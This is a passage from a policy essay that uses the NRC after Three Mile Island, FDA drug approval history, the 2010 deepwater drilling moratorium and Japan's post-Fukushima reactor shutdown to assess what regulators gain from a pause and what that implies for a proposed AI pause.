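The NRC ended the halt in stages. It allowed fuel loading and low-power testing again in February 1980, after about eleven months, and issued the first full-power licence that August, after about seventeen months. It licensed more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years. It did not allow the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to restart until 1985.

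The NRC used the time to re-examine its safety requirements. The agency and the industry had worried most about a break in a large pipe, but a small fault and a series of human errors had destroyed this reactor. The NRC therefore tightened operator training and testing, had control rooms assessed and promoted the use of simulators. It put at least two resident inspectors at each plant site and paid more attention to small leaks. It also required utilities to plan for evacuating people within ten miles of a plant.

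The inquiry into the accident found that similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The NRC could have learned this earlier, but it seems to have taken the accident to make anyone look. The NRC then set up an office to study operating data.

Writing the requirements was much quicker than meeting them. The NRC published its action plan in May 1980, three months after it had started allowing low-power tests again. More than ten years later, Taylor (1990), in *Implementation of the TMI Action Plan*, reported to the commissioners that the plan had produced 13,863 applicable requirements across 114 licensed reactors, or about 120 for each. The companies had met almost 99 percent of them, and 180 were still open.

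Some of the last few open requirements addressed confusing instruments, one of the causes of the accident. Sixty-four concerned detailed reviews of control-room design, and 47 concerned consoles that show operators the state of the plant's safety systems. Control-room work at the Haddam Neck plant and one reactor at Millstone, both in Connecticut, was not expected to be finished until December 1995. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1993) told a congressman that by September 1993, 61 requirements were open at 109 operating plants.

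These figures somewhat overstate the delay. More than half of the 61 belonged to the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where the owner had kept reactors shut for years, and reactors pose little danger while shut. Companies also often waited for a refuelling shutdown before changing equipment. But a halt of eleven or even seventeen months gave the NRC only enough time to decide what to ask for, not enough for plants to put everything right, and the NRC then let plants start up while much of the work was unfinished.

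The NRC would surely have reviewed its rules after such an accident even without the halt, so it is hard to judge how much the halt added. Walker and Wellock call their conclusions about events after 1979 preliminary. The halt did at least free licensing staff for the review and give utilities with finished plants a strong reason to cooperate.

It also came at an unusually easy time. Utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so most of the designs the NRC licensed in the 1980s were ones it had first approved in the 1970s. Nothing made the new requirements obsolete, whereas more advanced models might make AI requirements obsolete after a pause. But an AI developer can often change software much faster than a utility can rebuild a control room.

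### Drugs: approved unless the agency objected

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began with even less power. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let the government act against adulterated or mislabelled medicines, but only once they were on sale. Companies did not have to show that a new drug was safe.

This lasted until 1937, when a manufacturer dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and killed about a hundred people, many of them children. Officials could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", officials would have had no legal grounds to seize it. A bill to strengthen the law had been before Congress since 1933, and it passed in 1938.

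The new law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it did not require the FDA to approve the drug. A company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180 days.

Default approval protects companies from a slow regulator, but it makes a shortage of reviewers dangerous. Under the 1938 rule, a product could go on sale even if nobody had read its application. A requirement for explicit permission would have kept that product off the market.

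In the best-known case, an American company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which stopped the application from taking effect. Doctors in other countries then found that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. If Kelsey had been ill or overworked, the drug could have gone on sale without anyone approving it.

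Congress ended default approval of new drugs with amendments passed in October 1962. Companies then had to wait for the FDA's approval and prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. In 1970 the agency issued regulations specifying what it would accept as an adequate and well-controlled study of a drug's effectiveness.

The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had let through since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. There were more than 3,000, far too many for its own staff to review. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assemble panels of outside experts, who finished most of their work in about three years. About a third of the products had no good evidence that they worked. The FDA then had to act on the findings, but companies often sued to keep their products on the market, and it was still settling cases in the 1980s. A regulator that gets its powers late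 must also deal with products that companies have already released, and outside experts can assess those much faster than the agency can remove them.

### Paying for more reviewers

By the 1980s the FDA had legal powers, written criteria and experienced scientists, but it had too few of these scientists. Companies commonly waited more than two years for a decision. People with AIDS and their supporters protested the delays, and manufacturers lost sales while their patents moved closer to expiring.

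In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies a fee for reviewing their applications. The fees had to add to the agency's ordinary funding for reviews rather than replace it. In return, the FDA agreed to targets, including that by 1997 it would decide most standard applications within twelve months.

| | Before or just as the fees began | About eight years later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing new drugs | Roughly 1,300 full-time posts | Roughly 2,300 |
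| Median time to approve a standard new drug | About 27 months | About 14 months |

The extra staff were probably the main reason for the improvement. The deadlines also changed how managers organised the work, and the agency talked to companies earlier about what their trials would need to show, so the companies submitted better applications. Critics worry that reviewers under a deadline approve drugs hastily, and that an agency may become too friendly with the companies that pay for its staff.

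The drug industry supported the fees because it could not sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, so a shortage of reviewers cost it money. AI companies have much less reason to pay for bigger testing bodies, since they don't need permission to release a model. If they needed permission, they might well lobby legislatures for more government engineers.

### When each regulator matured

| Mark of maturity | Nuclear power | Drugs |
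|---|---|---|
| Independent power to refuse | 1975 | 1962 |
| Written technical criteria | 1971 | 1970 |
| Enough trained reviewers | Probably the late 1970s, when orders dried up | Mid-1990s |
| Predictable decisions | 1989 on paper | Mid-1990s |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. From 1938 the FDA could object to unsafe drugs, for example, but it did not have full approval power until 1962. The date by which the nuclear regulator had enough reviewers is the weakest, because it reflects a collapse in applications more than success in recruiting.

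It is also hard to say when reactor licensing became predictable. In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule that offered a single combined licence as an alternative to the old two-step process. According to an NRC timeline, this was partly to make licensing more predictable. The NRC did not issue the first such licence for a reactor until 2012. Under the existing system, a company could finish a plant and still be unable to use it. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island built it and received a low-power licence, but New York State refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC could not compel the state to do so, and the plant never went into commercial service.

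Nuclear licensing took about 35 years from the 1954 act to acquire all four marks, even on the generous reading. Drug regulation took nearly 60 years from the first advance reviews in 1938, and nearly 90 from the 1906 act.

### Which delays a pause could have shortened

Most of the FDA's delay came from slow legislation and a lack of money rather than from the time needed to learn. The country had no advance review of drugs for 32 years, then kept default approval for another 24, because Congress had not passed a stronger law. The shortage of reviewers that followed was mainly due to a lack of money, and it eased within a few years once the FDA began collecting fees. Scientists did have to learn how to run good clinical trials, but much of that happened between the 1940s and the 1960s, while the law stayed the same. A pause in drug development would therefore have been a very poor way to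 speed up the regulator, and patients would have gone without new medicines in the meantime.

One exception is the review of old drugs, which the FDA had to carry out while new applications kept arriving. A temporary halt would have freed reviewers for the backlog, but it would not have shortened the lawsuits.

Nuclear regulators had more to learn. Nobody could have written sound rules for emergency cooling in 1954, when large reactors did not exist. But learning took longer than necessary because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) moved money away from the tests it would have learned most from. Creating an independent regulator took twenty years, mainly because Congress did not want to split the AEC, though concern about finding enough staff was a sincere reason for waiting in the 1950s.

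Accidents account for some of the delay in both fields, mainly because of how they changed what politicians and officials were prepared to do. Chemists learned little from the 1937 poisonings, because there were already reports that the solvent was toxic. Engineers learned more from Three Mile Island, but there had been earlier warnings at other plants. A pause gives a regulator time to study the warnings it already has, but it can't give the regulator a motive to act on them.

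The best time for a pause was probably the mid-1960s, when the AEC already had legal powers and a working procedure but was falling behind. It could have kept licensing reactors up to the size of Oyster Creek and refused permits for anything larger until that plant had run for a year or two. This would have given its staff time to test emergency cooling and gather operating experience before approving reactors twice as big. A halt to all reactors would have worked less well, because it would have stopped Oyster Creek too.

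## The 2010 US offshore drilling moratorium

In 2010, after the largest marine oil spill in its history, the United States stopped companies from drilling new wells in deep water but let them keep pumping oil from existing ones. A selective halt like this might have helped the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s. The drilling halt was meant to last six months, the same length as the AI pause proposed in 2023, but officially ended after four and a half. The regulator already had legal powers, staff and a permit system, so it was much better placed to use the time than most AI bodies would be.

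### Nine months from the ban to the first permit

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded off Louisiana, killing 11 people. Oil flowed for 87 days from the well, nearly 5,000 feet below the surface. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior. For almost thirty years it had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety, a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

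| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2010 | Interior Secretary Ken Salazar orders the break-up of the Minerals Management Service |
| 30 May 2010 | Six-month moratorium begins in water at least 500 feet deep |
| 22 June 2010 | A federal judge blocks the moratorium |
| 12 July 2010 | Salazar announces a second moratorium |
| 30 September 2010 | Interior announces new drilling and workplace safety rules |
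| 12 October 2010 | Salazar ends the moratorium |
| 28 February 2011 | Interior issues the first new deepwater permit |
| 1 October 2011 | Separate leasing and safety bureaus open |

Offshore service companies sued over the first moratorium, and Judge Martin Feldman blocked it after about three weeks because he thought the order was probably arbitrary. Experts who had advised the Interior Department also complained that the order went further than the draft they had reviewed, which would have banned only new drilling in water deeper than 1,000 feet. An appeals court declined to restore the ban, partly because the government had not shown that anyone was likely to start drilling during the appeal, according to Oilfield Wiki's *2010 United States deepwater drilling moratorium*.

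Salazar's official reasons were fuller the second time and included gaining time to prepare. As GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) summarises them, the halt would give government and industry time to work out how to contain a deepwater blowout, make sure enough equipment was available for another big spill, and let investigators gather evidence about the cause.

The first permit came 139 days after the moratorium ended, slightly longer than the 135 days from the first order to the moratorium's end. It went to Noble Energy, which had already drilled more than 13,000 of a planned 19,000 feet when the ban began, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Gulf of Mexico Opens for More Deepwater Drilling* (2011). Oil and Gas Investor reports that the permit was technically for a sidetrack, a new path from an existing well, but officials treated it as a new well because Noble needed a plan for containing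 a blowout.

### Emergency rules and containment equipment

Interior finished two important rules during the halt. The drilling rule required professional engineers to certify the cement in a well, and outside experts to certify the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well that runs out of control. Companies also needed an official's approval before replacing heavy drilling fluid with a lighter one. The workplace rule required them to run a safety management programme.

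Officials could move this quickly because much of the content already existed. Pew (2011) notes that both rules turned voluntary standards into requirements, and Interior had proposed the workplace rule in 2009, the year before the accident. Seven weeks after the explosion, Interior sent companies a notice containing several of the drilling rule's requirements, and it later issued the rule through an emergency procedure. An AI regulator would have fewer established standards to copy.

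Interior also changed how it reviewed drilling plans. In 2008 it had reduced the information companies had to provide about possible blowouts. In June 2010 it reversed part of that policy and asked for detailed worst-case estimates. From August it required an environmental assessment for every deepwater plan, whereas it had often exempted plans from further analysis before.

The containment equipment came soon after the halt. Oil companies formed two non-profit organisations to supply it, including capping stacks, which fit over a damaged well and stop the flow. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2012) found that most of the equipment was existing technology that engineers had modified. The industry could probably have prepared much of it years earlier, but regulators had not required companies to show that they had it. The halt seems to have helped more by giving companies a motive to prepare the equipment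 than by giving them time to invent it.

Noble received its permit after showing that it and a contractor, Helix, could cap and contain a blowout. Noble's worst-case spill was 69,700 barrels a day, according to AFP's *US awards first deepwater permit post-Gulf spill* (2011).

More thorough rules took far longer. Interior and the Coast Guard did not report on their joint investigation until September 2011, eleven months after the moratorium ended. Interior issued its main rule on well control, with detailed requirements for designing, testing and maintaining blowout preventers, in April 2016. Officials had time to write emergency rules during the halt, but it ended well before they had all the evidence Salazar had wanted to collect.

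### Pressure to resume, and leverage over companies

Salazar ended the moratorium about seven weeks early. He said the new regulations and the industry's safety measures had made another accident less likely, according to JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium* (2010). In *After a Pause for Breath, Let's Drill Baby…*, written for the campaign group Oil Change International, Rowell (2010) thought the government had given in to the oil industry and the Gulf states.

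Salazar was under heavy pressure to end the moratorium. A federal report in September estimated that it could temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 Gulf Coast jobs, and congressional elections were three weeks away when he lifted it. But he waited until the new rules were ready. Political pressure may have determined how soon after that the moratorium ended, but it did not stop Interior from finishing its most urgent work.

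The end of the ban left much unresolved for the companies. *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf* (Daly, 2010), an Associated Press report, described doubts about what the new requirements meant and how soon jobs would return. Shallow-water drilling had suffered too, although the moratorium did not cover it. In December, twelve industry groups formed a coalition against what they called a "de facto" moratorium.

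In February 2011 Feldman ordered Interior to act within 30 days on several pending permits, and about two weeks later Noble got its permit. The order may have hurried officials, but containment equipment was also becoming available that month, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

Supporters of the halt can reasonably argue that it gave the regulator leverage. Companies were losing money on idle rigs and could resume drilling only by meeting the new requirements. This probably explains why they paid for containment equipment so quickly.

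However, much of Interior's leverage came from the ordinary permit system. The law gave the department 30 days to decide on an exploration plan but set no deadline for a drilling permit, so the department could keep rigs waiting after the moratorium ended. The moratorium mainly stopped companies from starting new wells under the old rules while officials wrote new ones. The British and American AI testing bodies do not issue permits. If a pause ended before they gained that power, they would immediately lose most of their leverage.

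### Nineteen more inspectors in two years

The moratorium did very little to increase the number of inspectors while it lasted. The figures below come from a January 2014 GAO report. The staff numbers are averages of the current and previous years, so they lag behind hiring.

| Fiscal year | Inspectors hired | Average inspectors employed | Petroleum engineers hired | Average petroleum engineers employed |
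|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6 | 66.5 | 11 | 152.5 |
| 2011 | 28 | 74.5 | 18 | 159 |
| 2012 | 21 | 89 | 21 | 178 |

Fiscal 2010 ended on 30 September, twelve days before the moratorium ended. So at most six inspectors joined in the first four months of the moratorium, and some of those six may have started before the explosion.

Departures offset more than half of the hiring that followed. By June 2011 Interior had hired 30 inspectors, but its net gain was only 15. By March 2012 it had hired another 13 and lost nine, bringing the net gain since the accident to 19. That is less than one inspector a month, compared with nearly three technical staff a month at the British AI institute.

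Hiring procedures caused part of the delay. For inspectors who started between October 2012 and March 2013, hiring took an average of 182 days from the time a manager identified the need. For petroleum engineers, it took 197 days. The government's target was 80 days. At that average pace, an inspector requested on the first day of the moratorium would have started almost seven weeks after it ended.

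Pay was a bigger problem for engineers than for inspectors. A new engineer could earn $30,000 to $40,000 more a year in industry, a difference of about 50 percent. Inspectors' pay was closer to industry levels, but federal conflict-of-interest rules disqualified many applicants. Interior also had few petroleum engineering graduates to choose from and could not easily hire foreigners.

Frank Rusco, the GAO official in charge of this work, pointed out in Rigzone's *Hiring, Retaining Staff Poses Challenges to US Interior Dept* that legal caps limited what Interior could offer. In February 2011, Interior asked the Office of Personnel Management for special salary rates, but the office refused because of a government-wide pay freeze. Congress then approved a 25 percent increase in basic pay for engineers, geologists and geophysicists in the Gulf region, which took effect in April 2012, two years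 after the explosion. Some staff in Texas gained nothing because they already received a larger supplement for working in an expensive area.

Managers made little use of the financial incentives they could already offer, a problem that more time alone would not have fixed. From fiscal 2010 to 2012, the offshore agencies gave only three recruitment bonuses to engineers and inspectors, and no retention payments. In 2011, the Interior Department as a whole spent about $1 million less on recruitment, relocation and retention incentives than federal guidance allowed.

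The reforms also made the inspectors' jobs less attractive. Being home at night was one of the main advantages of working for the agency instead of industry, but inspectors now had to spend more days offshore watching tests of blowout preventers. In December 2010 Interior's inspector general reported that engineers in the Gulf were working extra hours and missing training because of staff shortages. The halt had evidently not freed enough of their time, probably because the new requirements slowed reviews.

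Three of the new safety bureau's seven offices told GAO that a shortage of inspectors had led them to carry out fewer inspections in 2012, and three said it had made their inspections less thorough.

### After the oil price fell

Oil prices fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016, and companies cut back on hiring. The downturn offers some evidence on whether a regulator can keep its experts more easily when the industry is hiring fewer of them.

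The evidence is better for recruitment than for retention. In GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016), officials said the downturn and higher government pay had probably helped them fill vacancies. The safety bureau hired more people in the first part of fiscal 2015 than in fiscal 2014. The leasing bureau reported in May 2015 that it was fully staffed, though its Gulf office had some vacancies a few months later.

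GAO also built a statistical model of why people left such jobs, using records on about 29,000 federal employees hired between fiscal 2003 and 2014. Employees were more likely to leave when energy companies' share prices were growing faster, which GAO used as a measure of the oil and gas market. Each extra $1,000 in pay was associated with about 2 percent lower odds of leaving. If that relationship held across a $30,000 pay gap, closing the gap would lower the odds by about 45 percent (0.98<sup>30</sup> is roughly 0.55), although this is a large extrapolation from the model.

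Retention therefore probably improved after 2014, but the model can't confirm this because its data end in September of that year. In fiscal 2015 Interior also obtained special rates of up to 35 percent above basic pay for key staff in 11 states. The higher pay and the weaker oil market would both have encouraged people to stay, and Interior had not evaluated how much difference the pay made.

Retention may not have had much room to improve. In fiscal 2012, while oil was still expensive, 10.1 percent of the safety bureau's inspectors left, compared with 9.1 percent of all federal employees. Farquhar (2014), testifying for Interior, called it remarkable that the bureau's retention was so close to the national rate. Still, each departure was hard to replace because the bureau had fewer than a hundred inspectors and hired slowly.

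An AI pause might help regulators recruit if it made AI companies hire fewer researchers. But officials at the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, expected drilling companies to start competing for staff again within 12 to 18 months, about as long as it takes to recruit, train and certify a new engineer or inspector.

### Training and computer systems

The regulator had no formal training programme for inspectors at the time of the explosion. New recruits learned mostly from senior colleagues, whose teaching varied in quality. In a survey by the inspector general, only 39 percent of inspectors thought they had enough training to do their jobs well.

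The Interior Department announced a national training centre in June 2011 and planned a course of 25 modules, but by December it had developed only one module. In 2013 it decided not to give the centre its own building, and used existing staff and contractors. Two oversight bodies recommended certifying inspectors in 2010, but in 2016 the safety bureau still had no certificate or proficiency exam for them. It had six full-time training staff, while the Bureau of Land Management had 59.

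The computer systems were also poor. For about half of the violations inspectors had recorded in the Gulf since 2000, the database did not show when the company had corrected the problem. The system for reviewing drilling plans accepted incomplete or inaccurate submissions, and officials feared that its replacement would fail, as an earlier project had.

Reorganisation took some of the time managers needed for these repairs. The Minerals Management Service became a temporary agency in June 2010 and then split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled permits and inspections, and a third office, which collected revenue. The split was complete by its October 2011 deadline, but senior officials told GAO that it had left them without the time or resources to write a workforce plan for the new bureaus. The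 safety bureau finished its plan in September 2013.

The bureau then began another restructuring in October 2013 and had not finished it when GAO reviewed it more than two years later, according to Petroleum News. The bureau had a mandate and a permit system, but it still spent years on work that had barely begun when the moratorium ended.

### Later reversals

Later administrations changed both the rules and the agencies. In 2019 the Trump administration loosened the 2016 well control rule, partly by dropping a requirement that companies use outside inspectors approved by the safety bureau. The Biden administration tightened parts of the rule again in 2023.

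In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would merge its leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection would stay separate, according to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026). The government had split the two bureaus so that one agency would not both promote drilling and police it (Schuler, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, 2026).

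There is also a practical argument for the merger. An industry association argued in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that having two agencies administer the same law can cause delays and inconsistent decisions, and GAO had warned in 2012 that the bureaus would depend heavily on each other. Senior Democrats thought the merger could weaken oversight and asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Interior still completed the merger within days (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

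Interior had promised that the transition would bring "no regulatory rollbacks". On 3 August, three weeks after the merger, it proposed loosening the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* (Schuler, 2026) described the change as a rollback. The department called it a targeted update and issued the proposal through the new agency, according to an announcement carried by Oil and Gas Online.

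## Japan's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima

The American drilling regulator had four and a half months to prepare. Japan's nuclear regulators had more than four years between the Fukushima Daiichi accident and the first restart under new safety rules, and for nearly two of those years no reactor was running. They also had a strong new law, a large budget and hundreds of engineers. Japan should therefore be the clearest test of whether time was the main thing regulators lacked.

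Japanese reactors have to stop about every thirteen months for inspection, and after the accident they stopped on schedule and did not start again. The government never ordered the whole fleet to close. At the Tomari plant in Hokkaido, the first reactor stopped in April 2011, the second that August and the third on 5 May 2012, according to JAIF (2025), the industry's trade association. The third was the last reactor running in Japan. The government made an exception for two reactors at the Ohi plant, which ran from July 2012 to September 2013, because it feared power cuts around Osaka.

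| Step | Date | Time since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake and tsunami cause meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi | March 2011 | |
| Last running reactor stops | May 2012 | 14 months |
| Nuclear Regulation Authority opens | September 2012 | 18 months |
| New safety standards take effect | July 2013 | 28 months |
| Authority absorbs its technical support organisation | March 2014 | 3 years |
| First restart under the new standards, at Sendai | August 2015 | 4 years 5 months |
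| International peer review | January 2016 | 4 years 10 months |
| Reformed inspection system begins | April 2020 | 9 years 1 month |
| Fifteenth reactor restarts | January 2026 | 14 years 10 months |

The halt had no fixed end date. A reactor could resume once the new regulator approved it and local politicians agreed. An AI pause could end the same way, with each company resuming when a regulator cleared it. Because Japan's halt covered existing plants, it was far more expensive than a halt to new ones would have been.

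### A new regulator made from old ones

The old regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In August 2011 the cabinet agreed on the outline of a reform, and in January 2012 it approved a bill. The government later withdrew the bill, and members of parliament replaced it with one that gave the regulator more independence, according to an annual report by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The new law was enacted in June, and the NRA opened in September.

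The founding act, in a translation by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), gives the chairman and four commissioners five-year terms and lets the prime minister dismiss them only on limited grounds. It also bars the NRA's officials from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions for unavoidable reasons during the first five years. The rule protects independence, but it closes off a normal career path for officials who came from the ministry and may have made the NRA harder to staff.

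Most of the NRA's early staff came from the old regulator. In March 2014 the NRA absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which had inspected plants and analysed their safety for the government since 2003. The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014) reports that the merger brought the NRA's staff to around 1,000. World Nuclear News' *More manpower for Japanese regulator* adds that some of the most experienced newcomers were to act as mentors.

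The Nuclear Regulation Authority had 1,025 staff that month and a budget of 63.3 billion yen for the year, roughly $630 million at the time. Eleven years later it had 1,064 staff. It grew large by absorbing existing organisations, an option AI regulators mostly lack.

### What the peer review found in 2016

In January 2016, 19 senior regulators from 17 countries spent twelve days reviewing the NRA for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) praised the NRA's independence and transparency, and how quickly it had put the lessons of Fukushima into its rules.

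The reviewers were much less impressed by its inspections. Inspectors had free access to a plant only during periods fixed by law, and at other times they relied on agreements with the companies. They could not begin one of the main types of inspection until the company applied for it. If they noticed a problem on an ordinary visit, they needed approval from the commission or a senior official to start a formal inspection. An earlier IAEA mission had criticised the complexity of these rules in 2007, and the approach had hardly changed since.

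By its own assessment, the NRA also had too few qualified people for its work, even though it had 920 full-time employees, more than 80 percent of them with technical backgrounds. That is over 700 technical staff, compared with about a hundred at Britain's AI institute. The NRA had about 180 nuclear safety inspectors. New inspectors worked under a senior inspector for up to two years, then took an eight-day course, or a five-day one for some types of inspection. The NRA had no regular retraining programme.

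Most inspection procedures were checklists. In one control room, the visitors watched inspectors check the indicators on their list while ignoring numerous alarms. The authority's descriptions of the skills it needed also left out human and organisational factors, although the Three Mile Island accident had shown their importance 37 years earlier.

Nearly five years of shutdown had not fixed any of this, mainly because the NRA put most of its effort into restart applications. Each company that wanted to restart a reactor had to apply under the new standards, so the shutdown created a large amount of work that would not otherwise have arrived all at once. The IAEA found that this left the NRA unable to keep its review guidelines up to date. The NRA's reviewers had received one lecture on the new requirements.

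After the review, inspection reform moved at a reasonable pace. In April 2016 the NRA promised to revise the law, nearly double its inspection staff and train some inspectors in the United States, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan Aims to Beef up Nuke Safety Check Competency After Bad Review* (2016). Parliament changed the law a year later, and the NRA introduced the new system in stages before it took full effect in April 2020. By then companies had restarted nine reactors.

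The new system follows an American model. Inspectors can enter any site at any time without notice and concentrate on the greatest risks. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020) records that in January 2020 a second team considered 10 of the 13 original recommendations settled, including the one on inspection. The NRA went from criticism to a working system in four years, which is quite fast, but it could have started in 2012. An outside review in the first year of an AI pause might reveal such problems early enough to fix them.

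### Reviews expected to take six months

When the NRA began accepting applications in July 2013, utilities and officials generally expected each review to take about six months, but even the quickest took more than twice that long.

| Reactor | Application | Decision | Length of review | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | Approved September 2014 | 14 months | August 2015 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2013 | Approved December 2017 | 51 months | January 2026 |
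| Onagawa 2 | December 2013 | Approved February 2020 | 74 months | October 2024 |
| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | Approved July 2025 | 145 months | Expected in 2027 |
| Tsuruga 2 | November 2015 | Refused November 2024 | 108 months | None |

The standards account for part of the delay. They required companies to plan for stronger earthquakes and higher tsunamis, as well as severe accidents and terrorist attacks. They also applied to existing plants, so engineers had to redesign reactors that had been running for decades. The NRA reviewed the basic design, the detailed construction plans and the operating rules. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* notes that these three reviews typically ran in parallel, so the number of reviews alone does not explain the wait.

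Geology caused the longest disputes. At Tomari, the operator and the NRA argued for years about whether a fault beneath the site might still be active. At Tsuruga, the NRA could not rule out an active fault under the reactor, and the operator had rewritten some of its geological data during the review. The NRA therefore refused permission. More reviewers would have helped only a little in either case, because the operators had to produce the evidence.

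The shortage of reviewers mattered more for the queue as a whole. By March 2014 companies had applied to restart 17 of the 48 idle reactors, World Nuclear News reports, and one reason for that month's merger was to handle the applications faster. The NRA had no written standard for what a reviewer should know, and new staff learned mostly by doing reviews.

Poor applications slowed the reviews further, and the authority was partly to blame for them. The IAEA gives the example of a fuel reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, whose owner submitted a deficient accident analysis because the NRA had not made clear what it wanted. Two years later the NRA was still examining the revised version. It usually raised questions in its almost daily meetings with companies rather than in letters. The public could watch some of these meetings online, but some companies doubted that they were an effective way to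 resolve the questions.

NRA approval did not guarantee a restart. In March 2016, weeks after two reactors at the Takahama plant restarted, a district court barred them from operating, and a higher court took a year to overturn the order. Local consent could take even longer. In August 2025, four reactors had the NRA's approval but had not restarted, according to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*.

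One of the four was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owns Fukushima Daiichi. The reactor passed its review in 2017, but the NRA banned TEPCO from operating the plant after finding serious security failings in 2021, and lifted the ban in 2023, according to The Independent's *World’s largest nuclear plant restarts for first time since Fukushima meltdown*. The governor of Niigata, the surrounding prefecture, agreed to the restart in November 2025. The review took only about four of the twelve years between application and restart.

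If developers needed licences when an AI pause ended, the regulator would face a similar rush, since they would all apply at about the same time. It would help that there are far fewer frontier AI companies than there were idle reactors. But competitors abroad could make an AI model obsolete in a few months, while a reactor still works after waiting six years for approval, so AI companies would press much harder for quick decisions. A new regulator would need written criteria before the first applications arrived.

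### Operators who had never run a reactor

The industry lost practical skills during the long shutdown. Nuclear Engineering International reports that about 60 percent of the people due to operate Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7 had no experience operating them. They had trained on simulators and at other plants.

Tohoku Electric, which runs Onagawa, prepared its inexperienced operators in much the same way. It also sent them to thermal power plants and paired them with veterans, according to Energy Connects' *Japan’s Nuclear Power Revival Threatened by Lack of Workers*. The company still called on-the-job experience "incredibly important", because workers learn to notice problems by being around a running reactor. Toshiba, which helped build the Onagawa reactor, has since sent its own staff there to learn, so the first plants to restart now also train workers for the rest.

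Regulators lost practice too. Before the accident, companies reported about 30 safety events a year to the government. In the three years from April 2012, they reported 9, 10 and 8. Fewer incidents are welcome, but they also give regulators fewer chances to learn how equipment and people fail. An inspector who joined in 2012 could spend the usual two years at a site without seeing its reactor run.

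The NRA later built a proper training programme. By 2020 new inspectors had to complete two years of classroom, simulator and on-site training and then pass an interview. The simulator courses covered starting and stopping a reactor, abnormal operation and severe accidents. The NRA had also sent several employees to the United States to learn the inspection system it was adopting. Inspectors practised the new system at Japanese plants before it became official, and some of those plants had restarted by the time it did.

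The NRA's experts were also aging. When it opened, most of its senior researchers were between 40 and 60, and many were approaching compulsory retirement at 60. The NRA replaced those who retired mainly with younger people, and in 2020 it told the IAEA that its researchers' overall knowledge and experience had declined.

An AI pause should do less damage of this kind, because people would keep using existing models and evaluators could keep testing them. Developers would be more exposed, because if they stopped large training runs for several years, the engineers who know how such runs go wrong might forget or leave, and fewer people could explain the process to a regulator's inspectors.

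### What the shutdown cost

Japan replaced most of its nuclear power with imported gas, coal and oil. The trade ministry estimated that the extra fuel cost about 3.6 trillion yen in fiscal 2013. Japan's greenhouse gas emissions peaked that year. Household electricity prices rose by about a quarter between fiscal 2010 and 2014, and industrial prices by nearly 40 percent, although expensive oil and renewable energy charges also contributed.

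Some of these costs have lasted. Dawn's *Japan prepares to restart world’s biggest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima* reports that Japan spent 10.7 trillion yen on imported gas and coal in 2024, about a tenth of its total import bill. Japan would have bought much of that fuel anyway, so regional prices better show the difference nuclear power makes. In January 2026 TEPCO's bills were at least 10 percent higher than those of two utilities that had restarted more reactors, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). Hokkaido Electric plans to cut household bills by 11 percent when its Tomari nuclear plant restarts.

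The NRA's budget for fiscal 2013 was less than 2 percent of that year's extra fuel cost. Japan could have paid for a very good regulator before the accident with a tiny fraction of what it later spent on extra fuel while the new regulator caught up.

The benefit is harder to measure. The Independent puts the cost of cleaning up Fukushima Daiichi at 22 trillion yen, about as much as six years of extra fuel at the 2013 rate. On cost alone, a six-year shutdown would have been worthwhile only if a second accident on that scale had otherwise been nearly certain. This comparison leaves out the 160,000 people who fled their homes, and Japan had good reason to be cautious when it had just lost a large area to radiation. Still, the NRA wrote its new standards within ten months of opening. A shorter shutdown that let the safest plants restart first might have brought much of the same benefit at a lower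 cost.

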